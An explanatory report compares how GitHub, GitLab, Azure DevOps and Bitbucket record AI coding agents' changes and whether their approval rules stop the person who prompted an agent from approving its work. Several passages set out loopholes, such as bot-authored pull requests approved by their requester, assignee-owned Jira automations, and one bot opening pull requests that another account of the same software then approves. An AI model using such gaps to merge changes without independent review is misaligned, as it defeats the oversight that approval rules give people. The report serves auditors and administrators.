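# Comparing GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps approval rules for machine-authored changes

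## How merge approvals work and who takes part in a machine-authored change

GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps are code-hosting platforms, which store the files and history of software projects and control who may change them. An administrator can require approval before a change is merged into the project, and can discount approvals from people who contributed to it. The designers of these rules had human authors in mind. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that takes an instruction such as "fix the rounding error in the invoices", edits the files, runs the tests and submits the result. The account that wrote the change may then not belong to the person who wanted it, so a rule that excludes "the author" may exclude the agent but not that person.

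### From commit to merge

All four platforms host projects that use Git, a program that tracks versions of files. A repository contains a project's files and their history. Each entry in the history is a commit, which is a snapshot of the files at one moment, with a date, a message and the names of those responsible. Git's glossary defines a branch as "a line of development". Most projects keep the official version on one main branch and do new work on side branches. Pushing uploads commits to the platform's copy of a branch, and merging brings the contents of one branch into another.

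Suppose Ana, a developer at a company that sells billing software, corrects a rounding error by hand. She starts a side branch, edits the code, commits the change and pushes it. Then she opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. GitLab calls this a merge request. The pull request has its own page, with her description, the commits, the results of automated tests and the diff, which shows what would change. Colleagues comment there, and a colleague who is satisfied with the change approves it.

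Nothing described so far requires anyone to wait for that approval. If Ana's account has write permission, she could push her commit straight to the main branch. An administrator prevents this by making the main branch a protected branch, where the platform enforces conditions on changes. GitLab's handbook for its own projects explains that protection and approval rules depend on each other, because an account that can push directly doesn't need a merge request, and the approval rules don't apply to its direct pushes.

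GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that a pull request can be required without anyone having to approve it; the number of approvals is a separate setting. A required approval is one that the platform counts towards that number. GitHub counts only approvals from people with write permission, so one from a colleague with read-only access doesn't count. An administrator can also require approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for particular files.

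When somebody tries to merge, the platform checks the conditions on the target branch. GitHub, for example, counts the approvals and looks for any reviewer whose request for changes is still open. It also looks at the required status checks, which are results that test systems and other tools report. If a condition fails, GitHub refuses the merge, and its *About protected branches* page gives the error a developer sees as "Protected branch update failed". If every condition holds, any account with write permission can normally merge, and that account may well be Ana's.

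An approval can also go out of date, for example when Ana pushes a commit after a colleague has approved, so the colleague has never seen it. GitHub records the diff at the moment of approval, and administrators can set it to cancel the approval if the diff changes. A milder option is to require approval from someone other than the last pusher, the account that most recently uploaded commits to the pull request's branch. GitHub describes this option as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends cancelling old approvals if the concern is that someone will slip new content into an approved pull request.

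All of this applies only to accounts without an exemption, a setting that lets a named account merge or push without meeting the approval rules. The platforms call this setting a bypass or an exception.

### The roles that an agent splits apart

When Ana made the change by hand, she did almost everything herself. If she gives the same job to an agent, several identities share the work. The agent often acts through a machine account, meaning any non-human identity that can act on a platform, such as a bot, an app or a service account.

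| Role | Meaning | Ana writes the change | Ana asks an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The person who told an agent to make the change | Nobody | Ana |
| Pull request author | The account that the platform records as having opened the pull request | Ana | The agent's account or Ana, depending on the platform |
| Commit author | The name in Git for whoever wrote the change | Ana | Usually the agent |
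| Committer | The name in Git for whoever created the commit | Ana | The agent, or a person who later reworks the commit |
| Last pusher | The account that most recently uploaded commits to the branch | Ana | The agent's account, until somebody else pushes |
| Approver | The person or account that approves the pull request | A colleague | A colleague, or perhaps Ana |
| Merger | The account that carries out the merge | Ana or a colleague | Any account with permission |

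When Ana writes the code, a rule that excludes the author, the committer or the pusher excludes her in each case. The choice of role matters much more when an agent writes it. A rule against approval by the last pusher prevents the agent's account from approving the change but still lets Ana approve it.

The requester is hard to identify because a Git commit has fields for its author, committer, date and parent commits, but no standard field for the person who asked for it. To exclude the requester from approving the change, a platform has to store that name elsewhere. If Ana gave her instruction in a chat program or an issue tracker, her name may be in a different system.

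### Author and committer in Git

Git's two name fields cause confusion even without agents. Suppose an agent commits a fix in the morning, and Ben, a colleague of Ana's, later moves that commit on top of newer work, an operation called a rebase. Git's detailed log would then show something like this invented entry:

```
commit 7d3e91c
Author:     billing-agent <agent@example.com>
AuthorDate: Mon Nov 2 09:14:03 2026 +0000
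Commit:     Ben <ben@example.com>
CommitDate: Mon Nov 2 11:40:27 2026 +0000

    Round invoice totals to two decimals
```

*Viewing the Commit History*, a chapter of the standard Git handbook, defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. In its example, a volunteer sends a patch to a project and a core member applies it, so both get credit. In the entry above, Ben is the committer but wrote none of the code. A rule that excluded every committer would still exclude him, while a rule that excluded only commit authors would not, even if he had added a line of his own during the rebase.

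Platforms rewrite these fields too. GitHub's launch announcement, *Rebase and merge pull requests*, explained that rebasing and merging with the new button makes the current user the committer and keeps the original author. Squashing instead combines all of a pull request's commits into one, and GitHub warns that this loses the information about who authored the originals. An auditor who reads only the main branch's history may therefore be unable to separate the agent's lines from Ben's, and should also look at the pull request.

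A bigger weakness is that both names are plain text. The manual for the commit command says that Git takes them from settings on the machine where the commit is made, and that the name "has no effect on authentication". Ana, Ben or an agent can type any name there. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, GitHub links a commit to a user by matching the commit's email address against the addresses on its accounts. A commit can therefore appear under Ana's profile even if she never touched it, although the link doesn't give anyone access. The identity of the last pusher is better evidence for an approval rule, because the platform authenticates an account before accepting a push.

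### Segregation of duties

All these exclusions are based on segregation of duties, the principle that nobody should both make a change and approve it for release. The US standards agency NIST covers this in its control AC-5. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says the control is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", meaning harm by a dishonest employee acting alone. *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of the P-SSCRM framework for supply-chain risk, says a company can, for example, deny contracted developers the privilege of moving their own code into production.

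Many companies need to demonstrate this to outsiders. GitLab's *Composite identity*, a documentation page about how agents act on that platform, names four frameworks that call for segregation of duties:

- SOC 2, under which auditors report on a service company's controls
- SOX, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate financial reporting
- ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security
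- FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services

GitLab says the four texts typically forbid a user from both writing a change and approving it for production. This is a vendor's one-sentence summary of long documents, so a company under audit should check it against its own obligations.

Auditors check more than whether an approval rule is switched on. *FISCAM* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing information systems, makes segregation of duties one of its six categories of control. It has auditors assess whether a control's design can meet the objective, whether the control exists and is in use, and whether it has operated effectively, which includes whether the organisation applied it consistently and at the relevant times during the audit period. Agents mostly cause problems with design. A rule against authors approving their own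 pull requests could be switched on all year and work exactly as documented, yet still let one person use a machine account to get a change into production.

Two security standards define the requirement precisely enough to test, but they differ. The *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), asks projects with many regular users to require "at least one non-author human approval" before a merge. Another machine's approval is not enough, but the wording doesn't make clear whether someone who instructed an agent is an author. At its highest level, SLSA's *Requirements for producing source*, part of a specification for software supply-chain security, requires two different "trusted persons", who are human by definition, to agree to a change, either as uploader and reviewer or as two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, including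 anything added during the review.

A useful benchmark for machine-authored changes is independent approval, meaning approval from a person who neither requested the change nor contributed any commit to it. This is stricter than OpenSSF's wording on who may approve, but it doesn't require a second human, as SLSA does.

### Four test cases

In Case 1, the everyday case, Ana asks an agent for a change, the agent opens the pull request, and Ana approves it. Does the platform treat Ana as an author or a reviewer? Although she has some claim to be a reviewer because she is reading code she did not type, her approval is not independent. If she were dishonest, she could ask the agent for exactly the code she wants and then approve it without an accomplice, which segregation of duties exists to prevent. Under SLSA, only one trusted person has agreed to the change.

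In Case 2, Ben adds a commit to the agent's branch, perhaps to fix a failing test, and then approves the pull request. He neither requested the change nor opened the pull request, so rules about those roles don't apply to him, yet he is approving his own code. The platform has to be able to discount approvals from people who contributed commits, and how it identifies them matters. If it checks the names on commits, it relies on editable text stored in Git. If it checks only the last pusher, it can miss Ben, because the agent may push a small correction after his fix and become the last pusher while his commit is still in the branch.

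Case 3 has no requester. An agent runs on a schedule, for example to update the outside libraries that the billing software uses each night, and opens a pull request that one person approves. That approval is independent and satisfies OpenSSF's wording, but only one human has looked at the change. The question is whether the platform can require a second human approval for machine-authored changes only. SLSA lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a standing exception, and mentions Dependabot, a bot that updates libraries, as an example. However, the robot's identity and code must be beyond the influence of any one person. An agent that follows a written prompt is unlikely to meet that condition if a single developer can edit the prompt. If the same developer also approves the result, Case 3 becomes a delayed version of Case 1.

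In Case 4, an agent works under Ana's own login, for instance as a tool on her laptop that uses her saved credentials. The pushes and the pull request come from her account, and the commits probably carry her name as well. Rules against self-approval work as they would if she had written everything by hand, but they don't limit what else the agent can do with her login. If her credentials allow it, the agent can approve Ben's pull request, and the approval will look like a human one. The platform needs a way to distinguish Ana from a program using her account or, failing that, a way to keep the program's credentials from approving and merging.

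## Which account each platform records as the author

An agent that works under Ana's login, as in Case 4, leaves only her name in the record. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers could have its own account, but vendors disagree about whether its work should appear under that account or Ana's. GitHub's own agent opens the pull request under the agent's name, while GitLab's agents open it under Ana's. Azure DevOps and Bitbucket record whichever account signed in, so the recorded author depends on how somebody connected the agent.

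The table shows the names recorded when Ana asks for the billing fix, except in the scheduled case, where nobody asks. "Git settings" means the agent or the person who configured it chooses the name.

| Platform and agent | Pull request author | Commit author | Committer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | Copilot, with Ana as co-author | Not documented |
| GitHub, another company's app acting as itself | The app's bot account | Git settings | Git settings |
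| GitHub, another company's app acting for Ana | Ana, with the app's badge | Git settings | Git settings |
| GitLab, agent that Ana starts | Ana | The agent's service account | Ana, with some exceptions |
| GitLab, agent on a schedule | Probably the service account | The service account | The service account |
| Azure DevOps, agent with its own identity | The agent's identity | Git settings | Git settings |
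| Azure DevOps, agent signed in as Ana | Ana | Usually Ana | Usually Ana |
| Bitbucket, agent with an access token | The token, under its own name | Git settings | Git settings |
| Bitbucket, Atlassian's coding agent | Ana | Ana | Not documented |

### GitHub: the agent's name first, the developer's second

GitHub records the bot account @copilot as the author of pull requests opened by its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent (called Copilot coding agent until early 2026). A developer can assign the agent an issue (an entry in the project's task list), mention it in a comment or type a prompt. The agent then pushes its commits to a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/` and opens the pull request.

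Ana's name appears on the commits. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot is the author of every commit it makes, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. Git has no co-author field, so that name goes in a line at the end of the commit message. Since March 2026 a further line has linked to the session log, where a reviewer can see why the agent made the change. The message on Ana's fix would look roughly like this invented example:

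```
Round invoice totals to two decimals

Co-authored-by: Ana <ana@example.com>
Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
```

The co-author line names the requester in the commit, but anyone can type one. Copilot's version is better evidence because the agent now signs every commit, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), and GitHub marks those commits as Verified. A Git signature covers the whole commit, including the message, so changing Ana's name would invalidate the signature. If Ben later rebases the branch on his laptop, Git writes new commits without Copilot's signature, and the co-author line is again text that anyone could have typed.

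GitHub's *Application card*, which describes Copilot's agents and their safeguards, covers the author, co-author, signature and log link but not the committer. An administrator can find the committer's name by running a trial task and checking Git's detailed log.

The agent's commits can also end up in a pull request that a human opened. Suppose Ben opens one, and Ana mentions @copilot in a comment to ask for another change. The agent pushes to Ben's branch. GitHub then records Ben as the pull request's author, Copilot as the newest commit's author and, if the usual rule holds, Ana as that commit's co-author. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Ana can also have Copilot change code on a branch before any pull request exists. If she then opens the pull request herself, she is its author. An auditor who searches only for pull requests by @copilot will miss both pull requests.

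In June 2026 GitHub began to show the developer more prominently on pull requests that Copilot opens. A search for `author:ana` now returns the pull requests that Copilot opened at Ana's direction along with her own, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*. The change began on the website and in the mobile app, and GitHub scheduled it for 16 July in its REST and GraphQL interfaces, which other programs use. A new dashboard labels the author of these pull requests as the user "with Copilot". Automatically generated release notes also began to credit the developer that month. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) gives an example in which the credit changes from @copilot alone to the developer with @copilot.

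These changes affect search results, labels and credits. GitHub mentioned no change to its approval rules in either announcement, so an administrator can't tell from the new label whether Ana's approval counts. But the search change can distort an audit. For example, if a company's monthly report used the REST interface to count human-written pull requests by author, and GitHub kept to its schedule, the count would have jumped in mid-July even though nobody was working differently.

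### Other companies' agents on GitHub

GitHub also lets customers use Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as coding agents, in a public preview. Each works through a GitHub App, a registered program that has its own permissions and can act through its own bot account. When an administrator allows the agents, GitHub installs apps called "anthropic code agent" and "openai code agent". Their actions appear in the audit log, but the apps don't appear in the account's list of installed apps, so an inventory of machine accounts compiled from that list will omit both.

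The account GitHub records for a GitHub App's actions depends on the token the app uses. With an installation token, GitHub records the app's bot. With a user access token, it records the person who authorised the app. In that case, the website shows the person's picture with a small badge for the app. The audit log also lists the person as the actor, but its `programmatic_access_type` field is "GitHub App user-to-server token". GitHub identifies OAuth apps, a separate kind of integration, as the user who granted access.

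In June 2026 GitHub (2026) launched agent apps, which let partner companies offer their own agents inside GitHub. They run on Copilot cloud agent, whose pull requests normally carry the bot's name. But the first time Ana uses one, GitHub asks her to authorise the app to act on her behalf, the arrangement that puts a person's name on the work. GitHub's introduction to agent apps doesn't make clear which account opens the pull request. A company should give each app a harmless task in a test repository and check which account is recorded as the author before writing any rule that depends on it.

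GitHub's most direct record of who asked an agent for a change is the audit log. According to GitHub, events that agents cause have an `actor_is_agent` field, which is always true, and a `user` field for the person who initiated the event. If the event came from an agent session, `agent_session_id` identifies the session. An auditor can trace the creation of a pull request to both Ana and the session without relying on text in Git.

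### GitLab: two identities in one token

GitLab started from the problem of access. A service account with broad permissions could show Ana a confidential file she has no right to read. An agent using Ana's own token would avoid this, but its work would look exactly like hers. GitLab (2025) introduced composite identity as the solution, first for an integration with Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q. Composite identity now covers most agents on GitLab's own Duo Agent Platform. GitLab calls an automated piece of agent work on this platform a flow.

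It works like this:

1. An administrator enables a flow for a project. GitLab creates a service account for the flow and adds it to the project with the Developer role, which allows it to write code but not to administer the project.
2. Ana starts the flow. GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account and contains her user ID, for example `user:123`. The ID sits among the token's scopes, which normally list what a token may do.
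3. Each time the agent tries to read or change something, GitLab checks both identities and refuses unless both have access. If Ana has the more powerful Maintainer role, the flow is still restricted to what a Developer can do.
4. GitLab treats Ana as the current user while it handles the request, then decides separately whose name to store on the result.

Administrators may not expect that, under the joint check, the flow can reach every project that both identities can reach, including projects where Ana has never used it. Owners of a top-level group can access everything in the group, so for them the only limit is which projects the service account belongs to. GitLab advises anyone investigating such access to treat membership as proof of permission only, because it doesn't show that the account read anything.

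In the last step, GitLab always records Ana as the merge request author. When the agent pushes commits with Git, the service account is the commit author and Ana is the committer. In effect, GitLab uses the committer field to store the requester, which stretches Git's definition of a committer, since Ana may never have touched the commit. GitLab chose both placements for segregation of duties, because its rule against self-approval checks the merge request author and an optional second rule checks committers.

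Whether GitLab records Ana as the committer depends on how the commit is made. If the agent creates a commit through GitLab's web interface or API, GitLab may sign it and replace the committer with an identity for the whole GitLab installation. But when the service account rebases a merge request through the API, GitLab keeps the human as committer. A company that relies on the committer field should check commits from each route its agents use.

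Composite identity also doesn't cover scheduled automations, as in Case 3, because they have no human user to put in the token. A scheduled automation runs as a dedicated service account whose role is the only limit on what it can do. That account is both commit author and committer, and presumably the merge request's author too, because there is no other account to name. The person behind the schedule can still be traced, since GitLab logs events when someone creates, changes or deletes an automation.

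Agentic Chat, GitLab's conversational assistant in the browser and in code editors, also works without composite identity. Administrators should assume that its changes look like Ana's own until they have tested it and found otherwise. For agents that a company builds itself, somebody has to turn on composite identity with code, because GitLab offers no switch for it on the page where an administrator creates a service account. Otherwise the agent is an ordinary service account, and its merge requests won't carry Ana's name. GitLab also warns against sharing one service account between several features, because the same account may then appear to both create and review a merge request.

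### GitLab's audit events since version 19.3

Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit events have recorded both the agent's service account and the person it acted for. When the agent performs the action, `author_id` is the service account's ID, and `author_name` combines the two names, as in "billing-agent on behalf of @ana". GitLab cuts this text off at 255 characters, so a program should identify the person from the separate fields `human_author_id`, `human_author_name` and `human_author_username`. GitLab includes these fields in events streamed to an outside log system and in events requested through the REST API.

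The additional `human_author` fields are absent if Ana acts herself and an agent is involved only incidentally. For instance, when she assigns an AI reviewer to a merge request, she remains the event's author. The fields are presumably absent for a scheduled automation too, since no human is linked to it, so their absence doesn't prove that a person performed the action.

An auditor needs several records to reconstruct what an agent did in a session. GitLab lists each session and its user, but deletes sessions after a retention period. Its `api_request_access_with_scope` events record the agent's REST requests but not Git operations such as copying a repository, so the auditor has to read the job logs for those. A company whose audit covers a full year should export these records before GitLab deletes them.

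### Is prompting the same as writing?

GitLab justifies naming Ana as author by saying that she directed the work and that the service account acts as a proxy for her intent. It argues that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing the code yourself. GitLab supports this only with a general summary of frameworks such as SOC 2 and SOX, and quotes no passage from them about AI prompts.

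The equivalence works well for fraud because, as in Case 1, a dishonest Ana can dictate the code. It seems weaker if she writes only "fix the rounding error", because the agent then chooses the code. But an approval rule can't reliably distinguish a vague prompt from a detailed one, so it has to be designed for the worse case, in which Ana dictated the code.

Ana may well notice mistakes in the agent's code that she would have overlooked in her own, because the code is new to her. Treating her as the author means her review doesn't count and a second person has to spend time on the change. That extra time is probably justified for a company that has to prevent one person from acting alone, but a two-person team that mainly wants to catch bugs might reasonably disagree.

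There is also a case for showing the agent as the author. When GitLab designed the feature, its *Composite Identity for Service Accounts* set out to make an agent's activity easy to tell from a human's, and planned for a designated service account to be the author. A colleague who sees only Ana's name on a merge request may assume that she wrote every line and can explain it. A company that wants stricter review for machine-authored changes also has to find them first, and it can't do that by listing merge requests by author if the agent's work appears under Ana's name.

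GitLab keeps the service account as the commit author, but a reviewer has to open the commits to see it. When two experimental settings are enabled, comments and status notes from an agent's session appear under the name of the person who started the session.

If writing a prompt counts as writing code, a change can also have authors whom GitLab doesn't record. Suppose Ben writes an issue that specifies the change line by line, and Ana only starts the agent on it. GitLab records Ana as the author. Ben is an author too by that standard, but his name appears in neither the merge request's author field nor the commits. Copilot's co-author line has the same limitation, because GitHub names the person who gave the agent the task. On both platforms, the person who started the agent is usually, but not necessarily, the source of the instructions.

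GitLab's argument is therefore a good basis for deciding who may approve a change, but it doesn't accurately describe who wrote the code. The record should name both Ana and the agent, because the approval rule depends on Ana's name and reviewers and auditors need both.

### Azure DevOps: a separate identity or a borrowed one

Azure DevOps takes its machine identities from Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of accounts. Microsoft's *Use service principals and managed identities in Azure DevOps* describes two kinds. A service principal represents an application in the directory, and someone has to manage its password or certificate. A managed identity is a service principal that Azure manages automatically, for programs that run on Azure.

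An administrator adds either kind of machine identity to the organisation much as they would a human user, with a licence and permissions. Neither kind can sign in through the website or create long-lived personal tokens, so the agent requests a token from Entra that expires after an hour. If the agent uses that token to open a pull request, Azure DevOps records the machine identity as the author. The identity's display name comes from Entra, and nobody can change it inside Azure DevOps, which helps auditors match names across systems.

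These identities have no email address in Azure DevOps, so whoever configures the agent has to choose one for its commits. The address should not belong to any employee, because a commit could then appear to come from someone who had nothing to do with it.

A service principal also has no built-in link to the person who gave the instruction. GitLab's composite token contains Ana's ID, but an Entra token for a service principal identifies only the application. The agent could write her name in the pull request's description, but that would be free text from the program under review. A company that needs the requester's name should record it in a system that the agent can't edit.

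Sharing an identity among agents causes a similar loss of detail. Azure ties a system-assigned managed identity to one resource, such as a hosted application, while an administrator can attach a user-assigned identity to several. If three agents share an identity, their pull requests all have the same author. With a separate identity for each agent, the recorded author shows which agent opened the pull request.

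Other agents work through a developer's account. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has an Azure DevOps integration in public beta that does this for code changes but not for reviews. According to Cursor's *Azure DevOps*, its Cloud Agents push branches, make commits and open pull requests as the connected Azure DevOps user. Its review tool, Bugbot, posts comments and test results as a service principal so that reviews continue when the person who set up the integration changes jobs or leaves.

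If Ana gives a Cloud Agent the billing task, Azure DevOps therefore records her as the pull request author, as GitLab would. Unlike GitLab, it doesn't put an agent's account on the commits. An auditor who sees the Cursor service principal among the organisation's users might assume that Cursor's work appears under that name, and so miss every change it wrote.

Users can start Copilot's coding agent from a work item in Azure Boards, the task tracker in Azure DevOps. They select a connected GitHub repository, and the agent creates the pull request there instead of in Azure Repos, the part of Azure DevOps that hosts code. Microsoft later let users choose a custom agent at the same step, but the pull request still goes to GitHub.

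Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* also states that the agent works only with GitHub-hosted repositories. Parts of that training unit are out of date, since it still lists unsigned commits as a limitation, which GitHub removed in April 2026, but it agrees with the release notes on which repositories the agent supports. A company that keeps its code in Azure Repos should plan without Copilot's coding agent unless a newer release note announces support. If it connects a GitHub repository instead, GitHub's author records and approval rules apply to the agent's changes.

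### Bitbucket: tokens, ordinary accounts and service accounts

Atlassian, which makes Bitbucket, offers two established ways to connect a machine to Bitbucket Cloud, the version it hosts. The simpler one is to sign up for an ordinary user account and let the agent use it. Only the account's name then distinguishes the agent from an employee. A name such as "billing-agent" helps, but an auditor has to trust that no person also logs in to the account.

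An access token leaves a clearer record. An administrator creates it for one repository, one project or a whole workspace, which is Bitbucket's term for a group of projects. According to Atlassian's *Access Tokens*, the token belongs to that resource, not to a person. Bitbucket still treats it as a user. According to Atlassian's *Authentication methods*, the website shows the token's name as the username, with a special icon to distinguish it from a human. Comments, pushes and merges appear under that name, and content created with the token remains after an administrator revokes the token.

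The commit author has to be set separately. Bitbucket generates an email address ending in `@bots.bitbucket.org` for each repository token, and Atlassian's *Using access tokens for a repository* tells users to enter it in Git's settings. *Git commits from unknown users in Bitbucket Cloud* explains that Bitbucket matches commit authors to accounts by email, so the commits will probably appear as Ana's if users leave her address there.

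The account that pushes a commit may have a different name from the commit's author. Atlassian's *Email notifications include the workspace name instead of the user's public name* gives this difference as the reason developers received notifications of their own work under the workspace's name after a push with a workspace access key.

A service account would be tidier. Atlassian's *Understand service accounts* describes how an organisation's administrator can create accounts that belong to no person and give them access to products such as Jira, Atlassian's task tracker. However, Atlassian's *Support for service or bot accounts in Bitbucket Cloud*, last updated in September 2025, states that Bitbucket Cloud has no such accounts. Selewski (2026), in *Service Account for Bitbucket cloud*, asked for a timeline in January, and Atlassian's support staff replied that the request was open and had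 no date.

Two undated tickets in Atlassian's issue tracker show that Bitbucket has begun to support service accounts, but only partly. According to *Adding Bitbucket Role to Service Account when Bitbucket UUM is enabled*, administrators can give a service account a Bitbucket role if the workspace uses Atlassian's unified user management, but the assignment silently fails if the organisation has no site for another Atlassian product such as Jira. A bigger obstacle, reported in *Bitbucket scopes are missing under API token for service accounts*, is that administrators can't select any Bitbucket permissions when they create an API token for a service account. Atlassian knows of no workaround.

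Neither problem appears to have been fixed by late 2026. Atlassian's *Changelog* for the Bitbucket API has no entry about service accounts between July and 26 November. So a service account can hold a role in some Bitbucket workspaces but can't get the API token that an agent would normally use. A September entry says administrators can now include access tokens, Atlassian's Rovo Dev agent and apps built on its Forge platform in rules about who may push or merge. For now, an access token is the better identity for an agent that should appear under its own name.

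### Bitbucket: who owns an automated session

Atlassian's *Generate code from a work item in Jira* says that pull requests and commits from its Jira Coding Agent list the person using the agent as the author. Ana starts the agent from a Jira work item, and it writes the code in a closed environment and can open a draft pull request. It can't exceed her permissions. The pull request author is the same as on GitLab, but no agent account appears on the commits. A reviewer can look for the session on the Jira work item, but sessions become inaccessible after seven days without activity, which is long before most audits begin.

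Automations make the human name less reliable. A Jira administrator can set up a flow that starts the agent whenever, say, somebody adds a certain label to a work item. Atlassian's *Work with Jira Coding Agent in automations* offers three choices for the session's owner:

- the connection owner, meaning the person whose connection the automation uses
- the user who triggered the flow
- the person assigned to the work item

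If that person is unavailable, for example because nobody is assigned, the flow fails and the agent doesn't start. Atlassian doesn't explicitly say that the owner becomes the pull request author, but they would if automated sessions work like manual ones. The run uses the owner's AI credits, and Atlassian invites them to review, approve and merge the result.

The third option has a serious flaw because it can let the person who specified a change also approve it. Suppose Ana administers the Jira space, writes the agent's instructions and chooses the assignee as session owner. She assigns a work item to Ben, which starts the flow. The pull request carries Ben's name although he asked for nothing, and Ana can approve it as an apparently uninvolved colleague. Ben might notice a pull request he doesn't recognise, but the control shouldn't depend on that.

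Setting the owner to the user who triggered the flow records someone closer to the real requester, though any Jira user may trigger a flow whose instructions an administrator wrote. A scheduled flow has no such user, so Atlassian recommends the connection owner, who may have set up the connection months earlier and never seen the task. Atlassian plans a better option for Rovo agents generally. Its staff wrote in *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook* that agent accounts with their own permissions were coming soon. Until the coding agent has such an account, an auditor should check the flow's owner setting and instructions before accepting the name on an automated pull request.

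## Stopping the author and the requester from approving

All four platforms stop the pull request author from supplying a required approval. They compare accounts, so Ana cannot give that approval if the platform recorded her as the author, but she can if it recorded a bot. Only GitHub documents a separate rule for the person who requested the bot's change, and it wrote that rule for its own agent.

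### Self-approval settings and their defaults

| Platform | Setting | Default | Can an administrator allow self-approval? | If the author tries to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | None | Self-approval blocked | No | GitHub refuses |
| GitLab | "Prevent approval by merge request creator" | Selected | Yes, by clearing it | GitLab refuses |
| Azure DevOps | "Allow requestors to approve their own changes" | Not selected | Yes, by selecting it | The vote appears but doesn't count |
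| Bitbucket Cloud | None | Self-approval doesn't count | No | The approval appears but doesn't count |

GitHub lets anyone with write permission approve a pull request except the account that created it, according to the engineering blog of Mercari (2024), a Japanese online marketplace. The same rule applies to bots. One Cursor customer wanted an automation to approve pull requests that another automation had opened, but GitHub blocked this because both used the account cursor[bot]. Staff at Cursor suggested connecting the customer's own GitHub account, so that the first automation would open pull requests in the customer's name and cursor[bot] could approve them. GitHub would then accept the approval because the accounts differed, even though the same software would still be doing both jobs.

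On GitLab, the rule is a checkbox in the project's merge request settings, available on the paid Premium and Ultimate plans. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* notes that the creator of a merge request can override the checkbox by editing the approval rule in that merge request, unless an administrator has also prevented such edits. An auditor who finds the checkbox selected should also check whether those edits are prevented.

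In the Azure DevOps setting, "requestor" means the account that created the pull request, which may not be the person who prompted an agent. Microsoft explains that if the setting is off, the creator can still vote to approve, but the vote doesn't count towards the minimum. An administrator who creates the policy from the command line must set `--creator-vote-counts`. Microsoft's example sets it to `true` with a minimum of two approvals, so the creator can supply one of the two.

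Bitbucket Cloud gives the same result as Azure DevOps's default, according to Atlassian's *Suggest or require checks before a merge*, but without an option to change it. Huang (2025), in *How to setup PR to be mergable*, asked on Atlassian's forum for a way round this. Huang owned the folder in question and thought it unnecessary to ask a second owner for approval. Atlassian's support staff replied that the behaviour was by design. (Without the Premium plan, Bitbucket only warns about missing approvals and lets the merge go ahead.)

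A merged pull request on Azure DevOps or Bitbucket can therefore show an approval from its own author. That approval had no effect on the merge, but a script that counts every approval will include it.

### Case 1: Ana asks an agent for a change and approves it

The table gives the results for Cases 1, 3 and 4 when the target branch requires one approval and the administrator has kept the default rule against self-approval.

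| Platform | Case 1: does Ana's approval count? | Case 3: what does a scheduled agent's change need? | Case 4: can Ana approve what an agent did under her login? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | No for Copilot; probably no for Claude and Codex; probably yes if another app's bot opened the pull request | One approval | No |
| GitLab | No if the agent uses composite identity; yes if it is an ordinary service account | One approval | No |
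| Azure DevOps | Yes if the agent has its own identity; no if it is signed in as Ana | One approval | Her vote doesn't count |
| Bitbucket Cloud | Probably yes if an access token opened the pull request; no for Atlassian's coding agent | One approval | Her approval doesn't count |

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells people who use Copilot's agent that their approval of its pull request won't count towards the required number, and that another reviewer must approve. A fuller GitHub page adds that the person who asked for the pull request can still submit an approval. While the agent was in preview, GitHub told requesters that they couldn't approve at all, though it mentioned only pull requests that they had started by assigning an issue. Microsoft's training unit on the agent still describes this older rule.

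Ana needs Ben's approval under either version, but under the newer one her own approval can appear on a pull request whose author is @copilot. An audit script that only checks whether the approver and the author are different accounts will accept her approval, so the script also has to look up who started the agent.

As worded, the rule covers someone who asks Copilot to *create* a pull request. Suppose Ben opens one by hand and Ana mentions @copilot in a comment to have a function rewritten. Ana neither opened nor requested the pull request, so her approval appears to count even though Copilot wrote part of the code on her instructions. Ben's approval also seems to count if Copilot opens a pull request for Ana and he asks it for further changes before approving. GitHub doesn't discuss either situation, so a company that relies on the rule should try both in a test repository.

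GitHub still expects Ana to read the code. In its advice to large companies, GitHub describes the person who triggered the agent as the first-line reviewer and co-author, and says the approver shares responsibility for the result. It also warns that the agent's built-in protections aren't enough on their own and recommends rules that require independent review.

The special rule probably also applies to the third-party agents Claude and Codex when a customer runs them through GitHub's own agent feature. GitHub subjects them to the same security protections, mitigations and limitations as Copilot cloud agent, and Microsoft's training unit lists the ban on requester approval among those mitigations. But this is an inference, since both GitHub pages that state the current rule mention only Copilot. It would be easy to test.

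There is no sign of a similar rule for other GitHub Apps. If the app opens the pull request in Ana's name, the ordinary rule stops her from approving it. If it uses its own bot account, GitHub would need some other way to identify Ana as the requester. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical example from Cal.com, an open-source scheduling product. The bot account of Devin, a coding agent, opened a pull request to speed up a slow function, and the requester's email address appeared only in the last line of the description. Three minutes later, a maintainer who was apparently the requester suggested a stricter test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the bot opened it. The approval came from someone other than the requester, as it should, but GitHub's documented rules would have accepted the requester's approval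 too.

GitLab needs no special rule because it records Ana as the author whenever an agent uses composite identity. GitLab points out that if the service account were the author, she could approve the merge request herself. This happens when a company has connected an agent as an ordinary service account. Because composite identity makes the requester the author, an administrator who clears "Prevent approval by merge request creator" to let people approve their own small fixes also lets them approve their agents' work. GitHub has no equivalent checkbox.

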